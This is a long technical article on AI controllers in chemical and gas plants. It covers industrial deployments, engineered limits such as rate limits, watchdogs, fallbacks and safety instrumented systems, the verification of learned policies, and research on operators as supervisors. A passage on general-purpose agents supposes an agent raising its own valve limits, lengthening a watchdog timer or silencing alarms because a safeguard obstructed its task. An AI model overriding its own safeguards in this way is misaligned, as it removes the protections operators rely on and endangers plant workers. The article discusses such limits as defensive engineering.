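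The agents work through CENTUM VP, Yokogawa's distributed control system, so that the plant's existing safety functions still apply. Engineer Live's *Autonomous control has reached a new milestone at Aramco’s Fadhili gas plant* adds that the interlocks remained intact. Neither account states how far an agent may move a valve, or what takes over when someone stops one agent while the others keep running. Because the amine stream is shared, the remaining agents would then be working alongside an operator or a PID loop, which their training may not have included.

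Engineer Live also writes that the agents can adapt to situations outside their training. Yokogawa, in its own definition of autonomous control AI, claims this only to a certain extent. The difference matters more here than at a butadiene column, because a mistake can send poisonous gas down a pipeline.

According to Yokogawa's first results, the process used 10 to 15% less amine and steam and about 5% less power, and it ran more steadily, with operators still intervening manually but far less often.

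The amine and steam figures may describe a single saving. If "amine usage" means the amount in circulation, and each cubic metre needs about 100 kg of steam, then reducing the flow from 1,000 to 880 cubic metres an hour also reduces steam use from 100 to 88 tonnes an hour, so both fall by 12%. If the term means fresh amine bought to replace losses, the two savings are separate.

Yokogawa called these figures initial and said a detailed evaluation was under way, although its chief executive said the results had "already exceeded expectations". In spring 2026, Control Global's *AI algorithm helps optimize AGR, and save amine, steam and power* repeated the figures and still described the evaluation as unfinished. Final results do not seem to have been published.

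The delay may simply reflect the time a fair evaluation takes. The unit runs more easily in cool weather, so the evaluation has to compare the same months with and without the AI, and the first full year after the October 2025 announcement ended only recently. Until Aramco or Yokogawa publishes that comparison, outsiders cannot tell how much of the saving came from the agents and how much from the weather, the feed gas or the attention engineers gave the unit during the project.

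### AI control as a standard function

Yokogawa's AI has usually run on a separate station connected to the control system. In November 2026 the company made AI control part of the control system. *「AI制御」に対応し「AI推定」機能を搭載した「CENTUM R7.02」を開発・発売* (2026) announces that the new version of CENTUM, on sale from 19 November, comes with AI functions as standard.

Gas Processing News' *Yokogawa releases next generation of CENTUM VP integrated production control system* (2025) carries the press release for the previous version, in which Yokogawa said it had already integrated its AI with CENTUM at a chemical plant. With the new version, customers can order this integration instead of needing a custom installation.

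The AI also moves into the field control station, the controller that runs the plant's loops, according to Le Fil IA's *L'IA de conduite de Yokogawa devient une fonction standard de CENTUM* (2026), a French news summary written by AI. Engineers program this controller by connecting function blocks on a drawing. Yokogawa defines a function block as the smallest element that performs control or calculation. A PID controller is one such block, and the AI would be another, calculating valve openings from a model that FKDPP produced in advance.

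If the AI does run as a block in the field controller, it does not depend on a connection to a separate station. A separate station receives measurements from the control system and sends valve openings back, so a crash or a broken connection can cut off the AI while everything else keeps running. Engineers can also place ordinary blocks between the AI and the valve, or keep a PID block ready to take over, all on the same drawing.

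The drawback of running the AI in the field controller is that the AI and its fallback may depend on the same machine. If the AI runs on a separate station and that station fails, the field controller can still hold the valve or run a PID loop. But if the field controller fails, any PID block inside it fails too. Control suppliers reduce this risk with spare processors. Yokogawa puts the safety system on its own station, so it does not share the risk.

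Le Fil IA reports that operators follow the AI block from their usual screens, as they would a PID loop. The familiar display should make it easier to see what the AI is doing and to switch it off. But operators can roughly predict a PID loop's next adjustment from the gap between measurement and setpoint. They can't do this for a controller that combines a dozen readings, so the AI block may need a quite different kind of supervision.

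Someone still has to build a simulator, train the policy and test it, so making the function standard does not shorten most of the work. The new location also leaves the AI's authority up to the customer, who could let the block move one valve by 2 points or a dozen valves through their full travel.

The same version includes AI Estimation, which Le Fil IA describes as a software sensor. It estimates a concentration or another product quality from temperatures, pressures and flows, and displays how much each one contributed. It runs on a separate station and moves no valves. The estimator has no authority under the five questions, but its errors could still affect a valve if engineers used the estimate as the measurement in a control loop. If the true impurity were 3% and the software estimated 4%, a loop with a target of 3% would add heat to remove an impurity that isn't there.

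Yokogawa's plans go well beyond either function. Its 2025 brochure, *The CENTUM VP R7 Journey*, sets out three steps. The first is better data for operators, the second is forecasts of where the plant is heading, and the third is a system that optimises the plant and tries to return it to a steady state in unforeseen situations without human help. The AI control block addresses part of the third step, because it can run valves that engineers have trained it to control, but recovery from unforeseen situations remains an aim.

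### Setpoints for a brewery and a Chinese refinery

Software that writes setpoints gets less news coverage than software that moves valves, probably because predictive controllers have written setpoints since the 1970s. In a plant that already has a working predictive controller, a new AI system must outperform that controller, which is harder than outperforming an operator who returns to a valve every 15 minutes.

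The clearest measured result for AI-chosen setpoints comes from a small brewery, where the AI could not write to the equipment. Craft Bank, in Kyoto Prefecture, used to ferment its Bank IPA 1 beer at a constant temperature. Control Global reports that Yokogawa used the brewmaster's data to build a simulation of the process, including the conditions that stress yeast. FKDPP then worked out a temperature schedule in the simulation. The brewmaster reviewed the schedule, set the temperatures by hand and checked the beer by taste and smell as it fermented.

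With AI in an advisory role, fermentation took 240 hours instead of 336, and the beer met all the quality criteria. Ignoring cleaning time, a tank could ferment seven batches in 70 days instead of five. This result is larger and more precise than any ENEOS has published for Kawasaki.

Control Global does not give the number of batches in the trial, and a constant temperature is an easy baseline to beat. A brewer who tried a few warmer schedules might have found some of the same improvement. The AI made its plan before the batch began, so the brewmaster would have had to notice and change the temperature if the yeast had behaved differently from the simulation. At Kawasaki and Fadhili, the AI responds to the plant as it runs, and nobody approves each response.

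Suppliers outside Japan have much wider ambitions. SUPCON, a Chinese control-system company, has developed TPT, a large AI model for time series (sequences of readings, such as temperatures over an hour). PR Newswire's *中控技术TPT获人民日报报道 赋能京博石化迈向AI驱动自主运行* (2026) announces that a People's Daily programme featured the model's use at Jingbo Petrochemical. The headline describes the company as moving towards AI-driven autonomous operation. That could mean that the AI advises operators, changes setpoints or sets valve openings, and coverage by a national newspaper is not evidence of how well the plant performs.

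### Agents for abnormal situations at Ruwais

The systems at Kawasaki and Fadhili mainly keep a running process steady. Operators also have to work out what caused an alarm and decide what to do, and Honeywell wants AI to take over some of this work.

The trial took place at Ruwais in Abu Dhabi, where the company Borouge makes plastics. Its crackers heat hydrocarbons until the molecules break into smaller ones, such as ethylene. Middle East AI News' *Borouge completes AI autonomous operations proof of concept* reports that Borouge arranged two projects in 2025, one with Honeywell on the Borouge 2 cracker and one with Yokogawa on the Borouge 3 cracker. Only results from the Honeywell project have been announced so far.

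Borouge announced in January 2026 that Honeywell's proof of concept was complete. *Honeywell Powers Industry-First AI Autonomous Energy Facility* (2026), a notice on the trade site Automation.com, says the results "indicate the potential" for an efficiency increase of up to 20%, 20% less downtime and operating costs up to 15% lower. Later coverage repeats these figures, which are estimates of what the technology might do rather than savings Borouge has made.

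The downtime figure would have been particularly hard to measure. Large crackers run for long periods between stoppages, so a trial lasting part of a year would include very few stoppages. A 20% cut in downtime also adds little output if a plant is rarely down. For a plant that is down 5% of the time, the cut would reduce downtime to 4% and raise output by about 1%.

In June 2026 Honeywell launched the product behind the trial, Experion Cognition. Honeywell (2026) describes it as "making recommendations and automated decisions" and acting on the operator's behalf to help resolve anomalies. The company's head of process automation spoke of agents "actively managing process abnormalities". These descriptions suggest that the agents can do more than advise.

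The announcements about the Ruwais trial do not establish that the agents controlled anything. None names a valve, a setpoint or a pump that an agent changed, or says whether an operator approved the change first. An automated decision could be a command to a valve, or a choice of which alarm to bring to the operator's attention first. The fact that the trial took place on a working plant shows only that the software received live data.

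The one measured result Honeywell reports is that, in several pilots, the platform made predictions on average 5 to 10 minutes before alarm incidents. Honeywell does not say in the release which of the pilots, if any, were at Ruwais.

On the example column, this would be like warning the operator when the level is at 62% and rising by 1 point a minute, with an alarm set at 70%. The operator would have eight minutes to look for the cause and open the outlet valve. But anyone could get the same warning by drawing a straight line through the last few readings. The AI is more useful than a trend alarm if it gives warnings that a simple trend would miss, for instance when a change in one part of the plant will reach another part ten minutes later. Honeywell does not report a comparison with a trend alarm, which would have shown whether the AI does this.

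Nor does it report how often the predictions were wrong. Suppose a unit has 20 alarms a day. The software predicts 18 of them, and also predicts 42 that never come. Only 30% of its warnings are then correct:

18 / (18 + 42) = 0.30

With 42 false alarms a day, agents that only recommend would give the operator needless messages to read, while agents that act would disturb a healthy process each time and may cause further alarms. A plant manager would need to know the false-alarm rate before giving an agent any authority, because a rate that is only annoying in an adviser could make an acting agent unusable.

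Emerson, another American supplier, makes a more modest claim for its Ovation AI Agents, launched in July 2026. Automation World's *Emerson Expands Ovation AI Portfolio with New Intelligent Agents* (2026) describes them as helping operators resolve issues more quickly and lists them under topics such as alarm management and root-cause analysis. On that description, a wrong diagnosis can waste time or send someone to the wrong pump, but the plant doesn't change until a person acts on it.

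Suppliers use the word "agent" for both kinds of product, and also for the FKDPP controllers at Fadhili, which have little in common with either. Generative AI, the technology behind chatbots, is one way to build an agent that explains alarms. Yokogawa's Karthik Gopalakrishnan told Control Global that users can add it to produce recommendations, "though not yet for closed-loop control". This is one supplier's view, and others may use generative AI for closed-loop control sooner.

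Borouge and Honeywell call the Ruwais trial the petrochemical industry's first AI autonomous operations. ENEOS had by then used AI to run its butadiene unit for three years, so the claim can be true only if it refers to the work of the whole control room. Honeywell planned to start selling the product in the third quarter of 2026, while Borouge, the customer, still planned to demonstrate the product's potential further and assess whether to use it more widely. Borouge's caution is probably the better guide to what the trial achieved.

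### The deployments compared

The table gives the companies' answers to the five questions about control authority. The first column of answers also covers the second question. "Not given" means that the accounts discussed above do not include the information.

| Deployment | What the AI may change | Range and speed | Conditions covered | Override and fallback | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
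| Yokkaichi butadiene column, from 2022 | Openings of 2 valves, by direct control | Rule-based limits, sizes not given | All seasons, daily changes in feed | Operators can stop it and return to manual control; existing interlocks and safety functions | 40% less steam for holding the level than under manual control |
| Kawasaki butadiene unit, from January 2023 | 9 valves, apparently by direct control | Not given | Changes in throughput | Not given | Better economy and efficiency than manual operation, no figures |
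| Kawasaki crude unit, from January 2024 | 13 valves, apparently by direct control | Not given | Crude switches, changes in throughput | Not given | Better stability and efficiency than manual operation, no figures |
| Fadhili acid gas removal, announced October 2025 | Direct control, valves not listed | Not given | Changes in ambient conditions | Existing interlocks and safety functions; fallback not given | Initial figures of 10 to 15% less amine and steam, about 5% less power |
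| Craft Bank brewery trial | Nothing; the brewmaster enters the temperatures | The brewmaster decides | Fermentation of one beer | The brewmaster can depart from the schedule | Fermentation in 240 hours instead of 336 |
| Ruwais cracker trial, 2025 | Not given; agents may only have recommended | Not given | Abnormal situations in live production | Not given | Potential gains only; in several pilots, predictions 5 to 10 minutes before alarms |

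## Engineered limits on an AI controller

Engineers limited what controllers could do long before anyone trained one by trial and error. Most of these limits work the same way whether a command comes from a person, a PID loop or a learned policy. They respond to a bad command in roughly this order, starting with software that checks the commanded value and ending with pressure relief valves.

The example column, with one change, shows what each limit does. The next unit now draws a steady flow from the bottom, so the AI has to control the level with the feed valve. Inflow equals outflow when the valve is 40% open, and each percentage point of opening above that raises the level by 0.1 percentage points a minute. The level is at its 50% target when the plant enters a condition that the training did not cover, and the policy starts to output a constant valve opening of 62%.

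### Range and rate

The control system lets the AI set the valve between 30% and 55% and move it by at most 2 points a minute. It therefore cuts the request to 55%, and the valve takes 7.5 minutes to get there:

(55 − 40) / 2 = 7.5

The valve then stays at 55%, which is still too far open, and the level rises by 1.5 points a minute.

| Minutes | Feed valve | Level | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 50% | The policy calls for 62% |
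| 7.5 | 55% | 55.6% | The valve reaches the top of its range |
| 17.1 | 55% | 70% | The high-level alarm sounds |
| 33.8 | 55% | 95% | The safety instrumented system (SIS) cuts off feed and heat |

Without the limits, the valve would have jumped to 62% and the level would have reached 95% in about 20 minutes. The limits delay the shutdown by 13 minutes but do not prevent it. If the valve were capped at 41%, the column would take seven and a half hours to reach the trip point, but the AI would have almost no room to refill a column that was running low. Because liquid accumulates, no fixed range wide enough to be useful can by itself keep the level safe.

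Range and rate limits work much better against sudden moves. A valve that slams open can send a surge through the column within seconds, and a rate limit prevents this regardless of what the policy calculates.

The rate limit also slows the recovery. Closing the valve from 55% to 40% takes another 7.5 minutes, during which the level rises another 5.6 points. Anyone bound by the limit must start closing the valve before the level reaches 89.4%, or the column will trip anyway. Engineers can avoid this by letting the valve close faster than it opens and by exempting operators from the limit.

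A range limit can also block the right command, as when a filling column needs its outlet valve wider open than the limit allows.

A limit that depends on the state of the plant is more precise. *Control invariant set enhanced safe reinforcement learning* (2023) describes a separate safety filter that replaces the policy's risky actions with safe ones. The filter needs the control invariant set, the states from which some permitted action can always keep the plant within its limits. With the valve at 55%, a level of 89% is inside the set and 90% is outside it, so the filter would start closing the valve by the time the level reached 89%. Unlike a penalty in the reward, the filter guarantees that the plant stays within its limits, but only if its model of how fast the column fills and the level reading are both correct.

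### Bad readings and silent controllers

Control systems check the signals that go into a controller as well as the commands that come out. If a sensor's current falls outside its normal range, the system marks the reading as bad, which catches a broken wire or a dead transmitter. Yokogawa's *A5.15 manual fallback, A5.16 auto fallback, A5.17 mode shedding upon computer failure*, a page from an instrument manual, describes a PID block that switches to manual mode when its input is bad, if engineers have selected that option.

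This kind of check can discard a correct reading. In Control's *A complex DCS quandary* (2024), contributing editor John Rezabek describes a refinery heater whose temperature went off the scale during start-up. The control system treated the reading as suspect and switched the loop to manual, which held the fuel valve where it was. Nobody noticed, the temperature kept rising, and the heater nearly burned out.

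The opposite error is a false reading that looks normal. The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) described one in its 2007 report on the explosion at BP's Texas City refinery. Shortly before the explosion, a distillation tower held 158 feet of liquid while the control system showed 7.9 feet. The false reading was 78% of the instrument's range, so a range check would have passed it. Comparing the flows in and out would have exposed the error, because operators had pumped liquid in for more than three hours without taking any out.

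A watchdog timer is an external device that detects when a controller has stopped. The controller's software regularly resets the timer while it is working. If the resets stop, the watchdog acts, for example by switching off a group of outputs. The first edition of IEC 61511, the International Electrotechnical Commission's safety standard for the process industries, defines the device this way (IEC, 2003).

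The timer's length is a compromise. If the AI crashed with the feed valve at 55%, the level would rise by 1.5 points before anything else took over with a one-minute timer, and by 15 points with a ten-minute timer. But a short timer may react to every brief network delay. A manufacturer's manual on ManualsOnline advises users to increase the setting if such delays keep causing loops to drop out.

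The watchdog would not react to the policy that calls for 62%, because the command is wrong but arrives on time. It may also miss an AI that sends new commands calculated from old measurements, unless the system checks the age of the data.

### What takes over

In the same manual, the fallback depends on what the host computer was writing. If it was writing the loop's setpoint, the loop switches to automatic and continues controlling. If it was writing the loop's output, the loop switches to manual, and the valve stays where it is until a person moves it. Under direct control, the fallback therefore depends on someone noticing, which the heater's operators failed to do.

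A PID loop on standby is a better fallback for direct control. Control systems offer "bumpless transfer", which starts the loop from the valve's present position so that the valve does not jump. If a loop with the gain of 2 and integral time of ten minutes used earlier took over when the alarm sounded at 70%, and the AI's rate limit did not apply to it, it would return the valve to 40% in about three minutes. The level would peak at about 72%. Yokogawa and JSR had no satisfactory loop of this kind at Yokkaichi.

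In the example, none of the checks so far would trigger the fallback, since the readings are good and the AI is running. Engineers could add a rule that switches to the PID loop when the policy calls for a value outside its range for five minutes. This probably means that the policy cannot handle the situation or that the range is wrong. The switch would happen with the level at 52.5%, long before the alarm.

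### Alarms, operators and interlocks

When the alarm sounds at 70%, the operator has almost 17 minutes before the trip. That is plenty of time on a quiet shift, but a controller that upsets one part of a plant can set off alarms in several others, so the operator may be busiest when the AI most needs correcting.

The CSB reports that the control system at BP's Toledo refinery recorded 3,712 alarms, an average of about 52 every ten minutes, in the 12 hours before a 2022 fire that killed two workers. AIHA (2024), an American occupational health association, notes that alarms peaked at 281 in ten minutes, whereas a person can respond to about ten in that time. The CSB recommended that the refinery prevent overfilling with engineered controls that do not rely solely on people. No AI was involved, but the recommendation applies to AI controllers too.

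An operator also needs a way to override the AI without going through the AI's own software, which may have crashed. A switch in the DCS is enough for ordinary control. For the SIS, IEC normally requires a manual shutdown, such as an emergency stop button, that is independent of the SIS's logic.

Interlocks act automatically, but the example column's only interlock protects the outlet pump at low level and would not act at a level of 90%. Engineers could add an interlock that shuts the feed valve at 85%, which would act 27 minutes into the example. However, if it ran in the DCS and used the AI's level sensor, a single falsely low reading could both make the AI add liquid and prevent the interlock from acting.

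IEC limits how much protection a company may credit to an ordinary control system. Under the 2003 edition of its standard, the company may count the system as reducing a risk by a factor of less than 10, and a note warns that part of the same system may have started the event.

### The trip and the relief valves

At 95%, the SIS closes its own valve in the feed line and cuts the heat. The AI may still output 62%, and the control valve may stay at 55%, but the closed valve upstream blocks the feed. Under IEC 61511, the SIS must normally hold the plant in this safe state until it is reset. If only people can reset it, the AI cannot restart the feed.

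The standard grades each safety function by its safety integrity level (SIL). A SIL 1 function reduces the risk by a factor of 10 to 100, SIL 2 by 100 to 1,000, and SIL 3 by 1,000 to 10,000. Even a good safety function therefore fails occasionally, and it acts only on the measurement its designers chose.

Relief valves are the last safeguard. They open when pressure exceeds a set value and need no software, so no controller can override them or switch them off. They protect a vessel from bursting, but the material they release has to go somewhere. At Texas City, liquid backed up in a pipe and raised the pressure from about 21 to 64 pounds per square inch. Three relief valves opened for six minutes and sent flammable liquid to a drum with a stack open to the air. The resulting explosion killed 15 people. The tower's high-level alarm had failed, and the tower had no automatic device to stop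 the filling.

Relief valves respond to pressure, but liquid can spill from one vessel into the next without raising the pressure enough to open them. The Toledo refinery's hazard studies had listed relief valves and the furnaces' safety systems as safeguards against one such overflow, but neither prevented it.

### Why the safety system is separate

IEC 61511 requires a control system that does not itself meet the standard to be separate from the SIS, and independent enough not to compromise it. Some simple arithmetic shows why. Under the 2003 edition, a company may not assume that such a control system causes dangerous situations less often than 10⁻⁵ times an hour, or about once in 11 years. If the SIS fails on one demand in 100, the column overfills about once in 1,100 years:

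11 × 100 = 1,100

The multiplication is valid only if the two failures are unrelated. Suppose the AI and the SIS share a level sensor that sticks at a low reading once in 11 years. The AI opens the feed valve, the SIS does not trip, and the column overfills once in 11 years instead of once in 1,100. A shared valve that sticks open causes the same problem. If the failure of a shared device would both upset the process and disable its protection, IEC permits the sharing only after an analysis confirms that the overall risk is acceptable. According to Emerson's automation blog, many existing plants share sensors and valves between the two systems.

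The same fault can also reach both the control and safety systems through their computers. *Integrated and Separate?* (2017), guidance from an industry group called the 61508 Association, describes a range of designs. In the least integrated, control and safety have separate computers, networks and engineering workstations, often from different suppliers. As integration increases, they share a network, then a workstation, and finally a computer. Suppliers of the more integrated designs use different hardware and software inside one product to limit common faults, and independent bodies certify the result. The association still concludes that cyber risk grows with integration, and that the same people may engineer and maintain both systems.

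Keeping the control and safety systems separate also makes it easier to update the AI. Engineers change control systems far more often than safety systems, and the association lists the freedom to do so as one reason for keeping them apart. Without this separation, a plant that replaces its AI model every few months would have to examine the safety system each time.

Technicians bypass a safety function to test or repair it while the plant runs, which temporarily removes its protection. IEC requires a key or password on the bypass switch and a warning to operators. In Control's *Latest IEC 61511 second edition updates*, the safety engineer Angela Summers explains that the 2016 edition also requires other measures to cover the risk during the bypass. An obvious one would be to switch the AI to its fallback until the safety function is back in service. The second edition also requires an assessment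 of cyber threats to the SIS, and IEC (2026) still sells that edition, with a 2017 amendment, as the main part of the standard.

In 2017, attackers targeted the safety systems of a Saudi petrochemical plant, which underwent at least two emergency shutdowns, according to a US Treasury statement quoted by CyberScoop.

### Harm inside the limits

A controller can do a lot of damage without breaking any of these limits. If a policy holds a steam valve slightly too far open and wastes half a tonne of steam an hour, the plant loses 360 tonnes in a month while every reading looks normal. The controller can also spoil product without tripping the SIS.

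An AI that trips a unit every month adds danger even if the SIS works perfectly each time. Each trip leaves the column in a safe state, but operators then have to restart it, and the CSB calls start-up an especially hazardous period. The Texas City explosion happened during a start-up.

Permitted moves can also combine badly. Suppose the AI controls both the feed valve and the outlet valve, and the hazard study assumed that operators would have at least 15 minutes between the alarm and the trip. Opening the feed valve to its limit raises the level by 1.5 points a minute, which leaves almost 17 minutes. Closing the outlet valve to its limit raises it by 1 point a minute, which leaves 25. Both moves pass the study separately, but together they leave only 10 minutes:

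(95 − 70) / (1.5 + 1) = 10

The combined settings of two valves are easy to check, but the 13 valves on the Kawasaki crude unit have 8,192 combinations, even counting only each valve's upper and lower limits.

A faulty controller would reach a bad combination of settings by accident, but an intruder who had taken over the controller could search for one, or keep the waste small enough that nobody investigated. Range limits, fallback and the safety instrumented system (SIS) guard against both faults and intruders, provided the intruder cannot change them.

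### Fixed policies and general-purpose agents

The limits described so far suit a fixed policy for a few valves. The controller that Donepudi and colleagues describe takes in measurements and outputs numbers for the valves. It cannot read a manual, log in to another computer or change its own permitted range, so engineers can list everything it can affect.

A general-purpose agent, built on a large language model and equipped with software tools, is much harder to bound because it may be able to change the limits meant to restrain it. If a plant gives such an agent access to the engineering workstation to diagnose faults, the agent might raise the feed valve's limit from 55% to 100%, lengthen the watchdog timer or silence an alarm, perhaps because the safeguard interfered with a task that an operator had set.

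Account permissions and the network limit what such an agent can do. Read-only access would let it diagnose faults without changing anything. The 61508 Association notes that a workstation shared between control and safety normally has access protection, and that plants can use two workstations instead. A plant with an agent on the control side has a strong reason to use separate workstations. The first question about control authority is which variables the agent may change, and the answer has to cover every setting on every system it can reach.

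### Can anyone verify a learned policy?

Safety engineers verify a device by showing that it gives the required output for specified inputs. An interlock with one threshold needs only a few tests on either side of that threshold, but testing a learned policy on a million combinations of readings, at one a minute, would take almost two years. The *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* explains that process plants typically need limits to hold at every step, in training and in service, while standard reinforcement learning methods mainly ensure that a trained policy meets them on average.

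Under the 2003 edition of IEC 61511, a company can rely on a programmable controller's past record to justify using it in a SIL 2 safety function only if a formal assessment shows, among other things, that the controller does not use artificial intelligence. This rule covers the safety system and leaves companies free to use AI for ordinary control.

Operating experience accumulates too slowly to show that an AI controller's dangerous failures are rare enough. After *T* hours without a dangerous failure, statisticians can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*T*. Showing a rate below 10⁻⁵ an hour would take 300,000 failure-free hours, or 34 years. Four trouble-free years at Yokkaichi, about 35,000 hours, show only that dangerous failures probably occur less than once in 16 months. Even that conclusion assumes the model stayed the same, but engineers replaced it at least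 once. Makers of ordinary controllers can pool the records of thousands of identical units, but this isn't possible for a learned policy that controls only one column.

Jang, Baek and colleagues (2026) write in *DEPLOY-RL* that operators have had no principled way, with statistical guarantees, to decide whether a policy is safe to deploy. They propose a test that searches a simulator for the conditions in which a policy begins to fail, such as sensor noise, delays and drift. The test uses these results to estimate how often the policy would fail in the conditions expected at the plant, then adds a margin based on 500 other policies. The policy passes if the total is at most 5%. If the test is inconclusive, the plant uses PID or predictive control.

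On a simulated paper machine and a standard simulated chemical plant, 4.4% of the policies that passed the test were unsafe, compared with 8.6% for the best rival test. When conditions differed from the assumed ones by 30%, the figure rose to 19.4%, or to 9.2% if engineers kept recalibrating the test. This is useful progress, but plant operators would hardly accept a one-in-five chance of a wrong approval as their only protection. Conventional control also did poorly on the same measure, with PID at 22.3% and ordinary predictive control at 18.7%.

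Those last figures support the usual reply to doubters, that plants have never relied on a controller being right. Nobody proves that a PID loop or a tired operator will behave well in every condition. The SIS trips at 95% no matter who or what filled the column, so its protection does not depend on anyone understanding the AI's policy.

A safety instrumented system (SIS) can protect against the hazards it covers if it is truly independent of the AI controller, but accidents become more frequent if the AI places more demands on it. Suppose the designers expected one demand on the SIS every ten years and built it to fail once in 100 demands, which gives one accident in 1,000 years. If the AI causes a demand every year, the same SIS allows one accident in 100 years, even though it performs as designed and its settings have not changed.

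IEC 61511 already requires companies to compare the actual number of demands on a safety system with the number they assumed. This is probably the easiest check for a plant with a learned controller, because it requires only a log of trips from before and after the AI took over, without access to the controller's policy.

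## Experiments, accidents and field reports on operators as supervisors

An operator at the example column has almost 17 minutes between the high-level alarm and the trip. If they have been adjusting the valves all shift, they already know what the column is doing and can spend most of that time correcting it. An operator who has been watching an AI do the job must first work out what is happening, and may not have moved those valves for months.

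### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, explained why watching an automatic system prepares operators poorly for taking over from it. The paper deals mainly with process plants and describes designers who think operators are unreliable and automate as much of their work as they can. This leaves operators with the tasks the designers could not work out how to automate, usually watching the automatic system and stepping in when it fails.

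Operators need manual skill to take over control of a process. Experienced operators can move it to a new level with few adjustments and it settles quickly, while beginners make it swing around the target. Skill fades without use, so a veteran who has only monitored the plant for a few years may control it like a beginner. The swings then make the original fault harder to find, because the operator can't tell whether they come from the plant or from the last adjustment. Operators usually have to take over when something has already gone wrong, which requires more skill than an ordinary shift.

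Taking over from automation also requires knowledge of how the plant behaves, which people gain by acting on it and seeing the result. Bainbridge doubted that classroom teaching could replace this experience. She worried that the automated plants of 1983 depended on operators who had learned to run them by hand, and that their successors would not have had that chance. Suppliers now sell autonomy partly to make up for the retirement of experienced staff, who are the people best able to take over from it.

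Operators also need to know the plant's present state. Manual operators sometimes came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. By that standard, an operator who only starts checking the plant's state at the 70% alarm would be ready to take over at about the time the column trips. The operator could still prevent the trip by closing the feed valve, which requires much less understanding than finding the fault.

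Monitoring a plant is also hard. Bainbridge cites studies showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. Plants therefore use alarms, but then someone has to notice when an alarm fails. Making operators write down readings doesn't ensure that they pay attention, because people can copy numbers without taking them in.

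Supervision is hardest when the computer makes better decisions than the operator. The operator cannot check the decisions as fast as the computer makes them, and can only judge whether they look acceptable. The operators who telephoned during the Yokkaichi trial to ask whether they could stop the AI were in roughly this position.

A good controller can also hide a fault by compensating for it. Suppose deposits build up in the example column's reboiler, so that the same steam delivers less heat. The AI opens the steam valve from 40% to 60% and then 80%, which keeps the temperature on target all week. Once the valve is fully open, the temperature starts to fall, and the operator takes over a column with no spare heating capacity. Bainbridge recommended that automatic systems watch for such unusual movements and make their own failures obvious.

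The paper's remedies depend on how fast a fault develops. A fault that develops in seconds needs an automatic response, but an operator can handle one that leaves several minutes to think. Where shutting down is simple and cheap, the plant should do it automatically. To keep their skills, operators could control the process by hand for a short period in every shift or practise on a simulator, although no simulator can reproduce an unforeseen fault. Plants that rarely need operators to intervene may therefore have to spend the most on training.

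### When the aid is wrong

Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, tested part of this argument in Berlin. They trained 56 engineering students to run a simulated life-support system for a space capsule, which automatically kept oxygen, pressure, temperature and other quantities within range. When a valve or sensor failed, the students had to identify the fault, order a repair and control the affected part by hand for the minute the repair took.

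One group of 14 worked without help. A second group had an aid that diagnosed the fault, and a third had one that also listed the right actions. The fourth group's aid carried out the actions once the student confirmed the diagnosis. Everyone worked by hand in the first and last of five 40-minute blocks, and the three aided groups used their aids in the middle three.

When the aids were right, students using them identified almost every fault correctly, compared with about 91% for the manual group. Those with the most automated aid needed 21 seconds per fault, compared with 28 for the other two aided groups, and kept the oxygen level within range for longer.

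At the end of the fourth block, the aid gave a wrong diagnosis for the first time. The researchers had warned the students that this could happen and told them to check, but 18 of the 42 aided students accepted it. Only 1 of the 14 students in the manual group misdiagnosed the same fault. The share who accepted the wrong diagnosis did not differ significantly between the three aids, so leaving the action to the student gave no clear protection against bad advice.

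Eleven of the 18 had opened every reading they needed to see that the aid was wrong. But they spent less time on each reading than the students who caught the error, and seem to have looked at the evidence without taking it in. A rule requiring operators to check the AI's advice before accepting it would not have helped these eleven, because they had already checked it.

The return to manual control in the last block did less harm. Students who had carried out the actions themselves kept the oxygen level within range better than in the first block, presumably because of practice, while students whose aid had acted for them did slightly worse. Manzey and colleagues call the evidence for this effect weak, and the groups did not differ significantly in diagnosing faults by hand.

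The students had used the aids for only two hours, which is enough time to become inattentive but hardly enough to lose a skill. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about an operator who has watched an AI for four years.

In earlier experiments in the same series, between 21% and 75% of participants followed a wrong diagnosis. Those who had never seen the aid fail in training were more likely to accept its answers without checking. As a partial remedy, operator training could include false advice from the AI, as long as the training takes place on a simulator.

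### Pooling 18 experiments

In 2014 Onnasch, Manzey and two colleagues combined this experiment with 17 others that had compared different degrees of automation. For each experiment they calculated a rank correlation, which is +1 if every increase in automation raised the measure in question and −1 if every increase lowered it. The table gives the averages.

| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with more automation |
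|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it fails | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload | 12 | −0.24 |
| Awareness of the situation | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation generally went with better results while the automation worked and worse results after it failed. The workload figure narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The correlations measure how consistently the results pointed one way, not how large the differences were, so a plant manager could not use them to estimate how much worse a takeover would go.

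The best-known finding of the meta-analysis suggests that people cope much worse with a failure when the automation has been choosing actions for them. Six experiments compared automation that only interprets information with automation that also chooses an action, and the correlation between this added step and performance after a failure was −0.90. An AI that proposes a setpoint has already chosen an action, so even advisory use would be in the riskier group. An AI that only estimates an impurity would be safer, as would the alarm-handling agents at Ruwais if they only predict alarms.

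The figure of −0.90 is weakly supported because only two of the six experiments measured manual performance after a failure, and both came from the Berlin group. These were the life-support experiment and the one reported in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids in States of Sleep Loss* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2011). Their correlations were −0.82 and −1.00, which average about −0.9.

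In the life-support experiment, students who received recommended actions but carried them out themselves kept their manual performance. It declined only when the aid acted for them. This suggests that advisory use may be a reasonable way to keep operators in practice, but there are too few experiments to say with confidence how much an aid can do before manual performance declines.

### How far students resemble operators

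Students took part in 14 of the 18 experiments. Of the other four, one used Air Force staff who were new to the task, and three used experts from fields such as flying and air traffic control. None of the 18 used chemical plant or refinery operators.

The Berlin students faced about one fault every seven minutes, drawn from nine they had studied the day before. A plant operator may wait months for a serious fault and then meet one that nobody has described. The students should therefore have been more alert than operators, which makes their acceptance of the wrong diagnosis more worrying. But operators know their plant far better than anyone can know a simulator after a day's training, and they can ask a colleague to look at the equipment.

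The meta-analysis found no sign that the experts were exempt from the trade-off, although three experiments are too few to be conclusive. The human-factors researchers Jamieson and Skraaning have a more basic objection. They doubt that experimental data can predict how people will perform in a reasonably complex system, because the system's behaviour emerges from the whole and is essentially unpredictable. They prefer to develop design principles by observing such systems.

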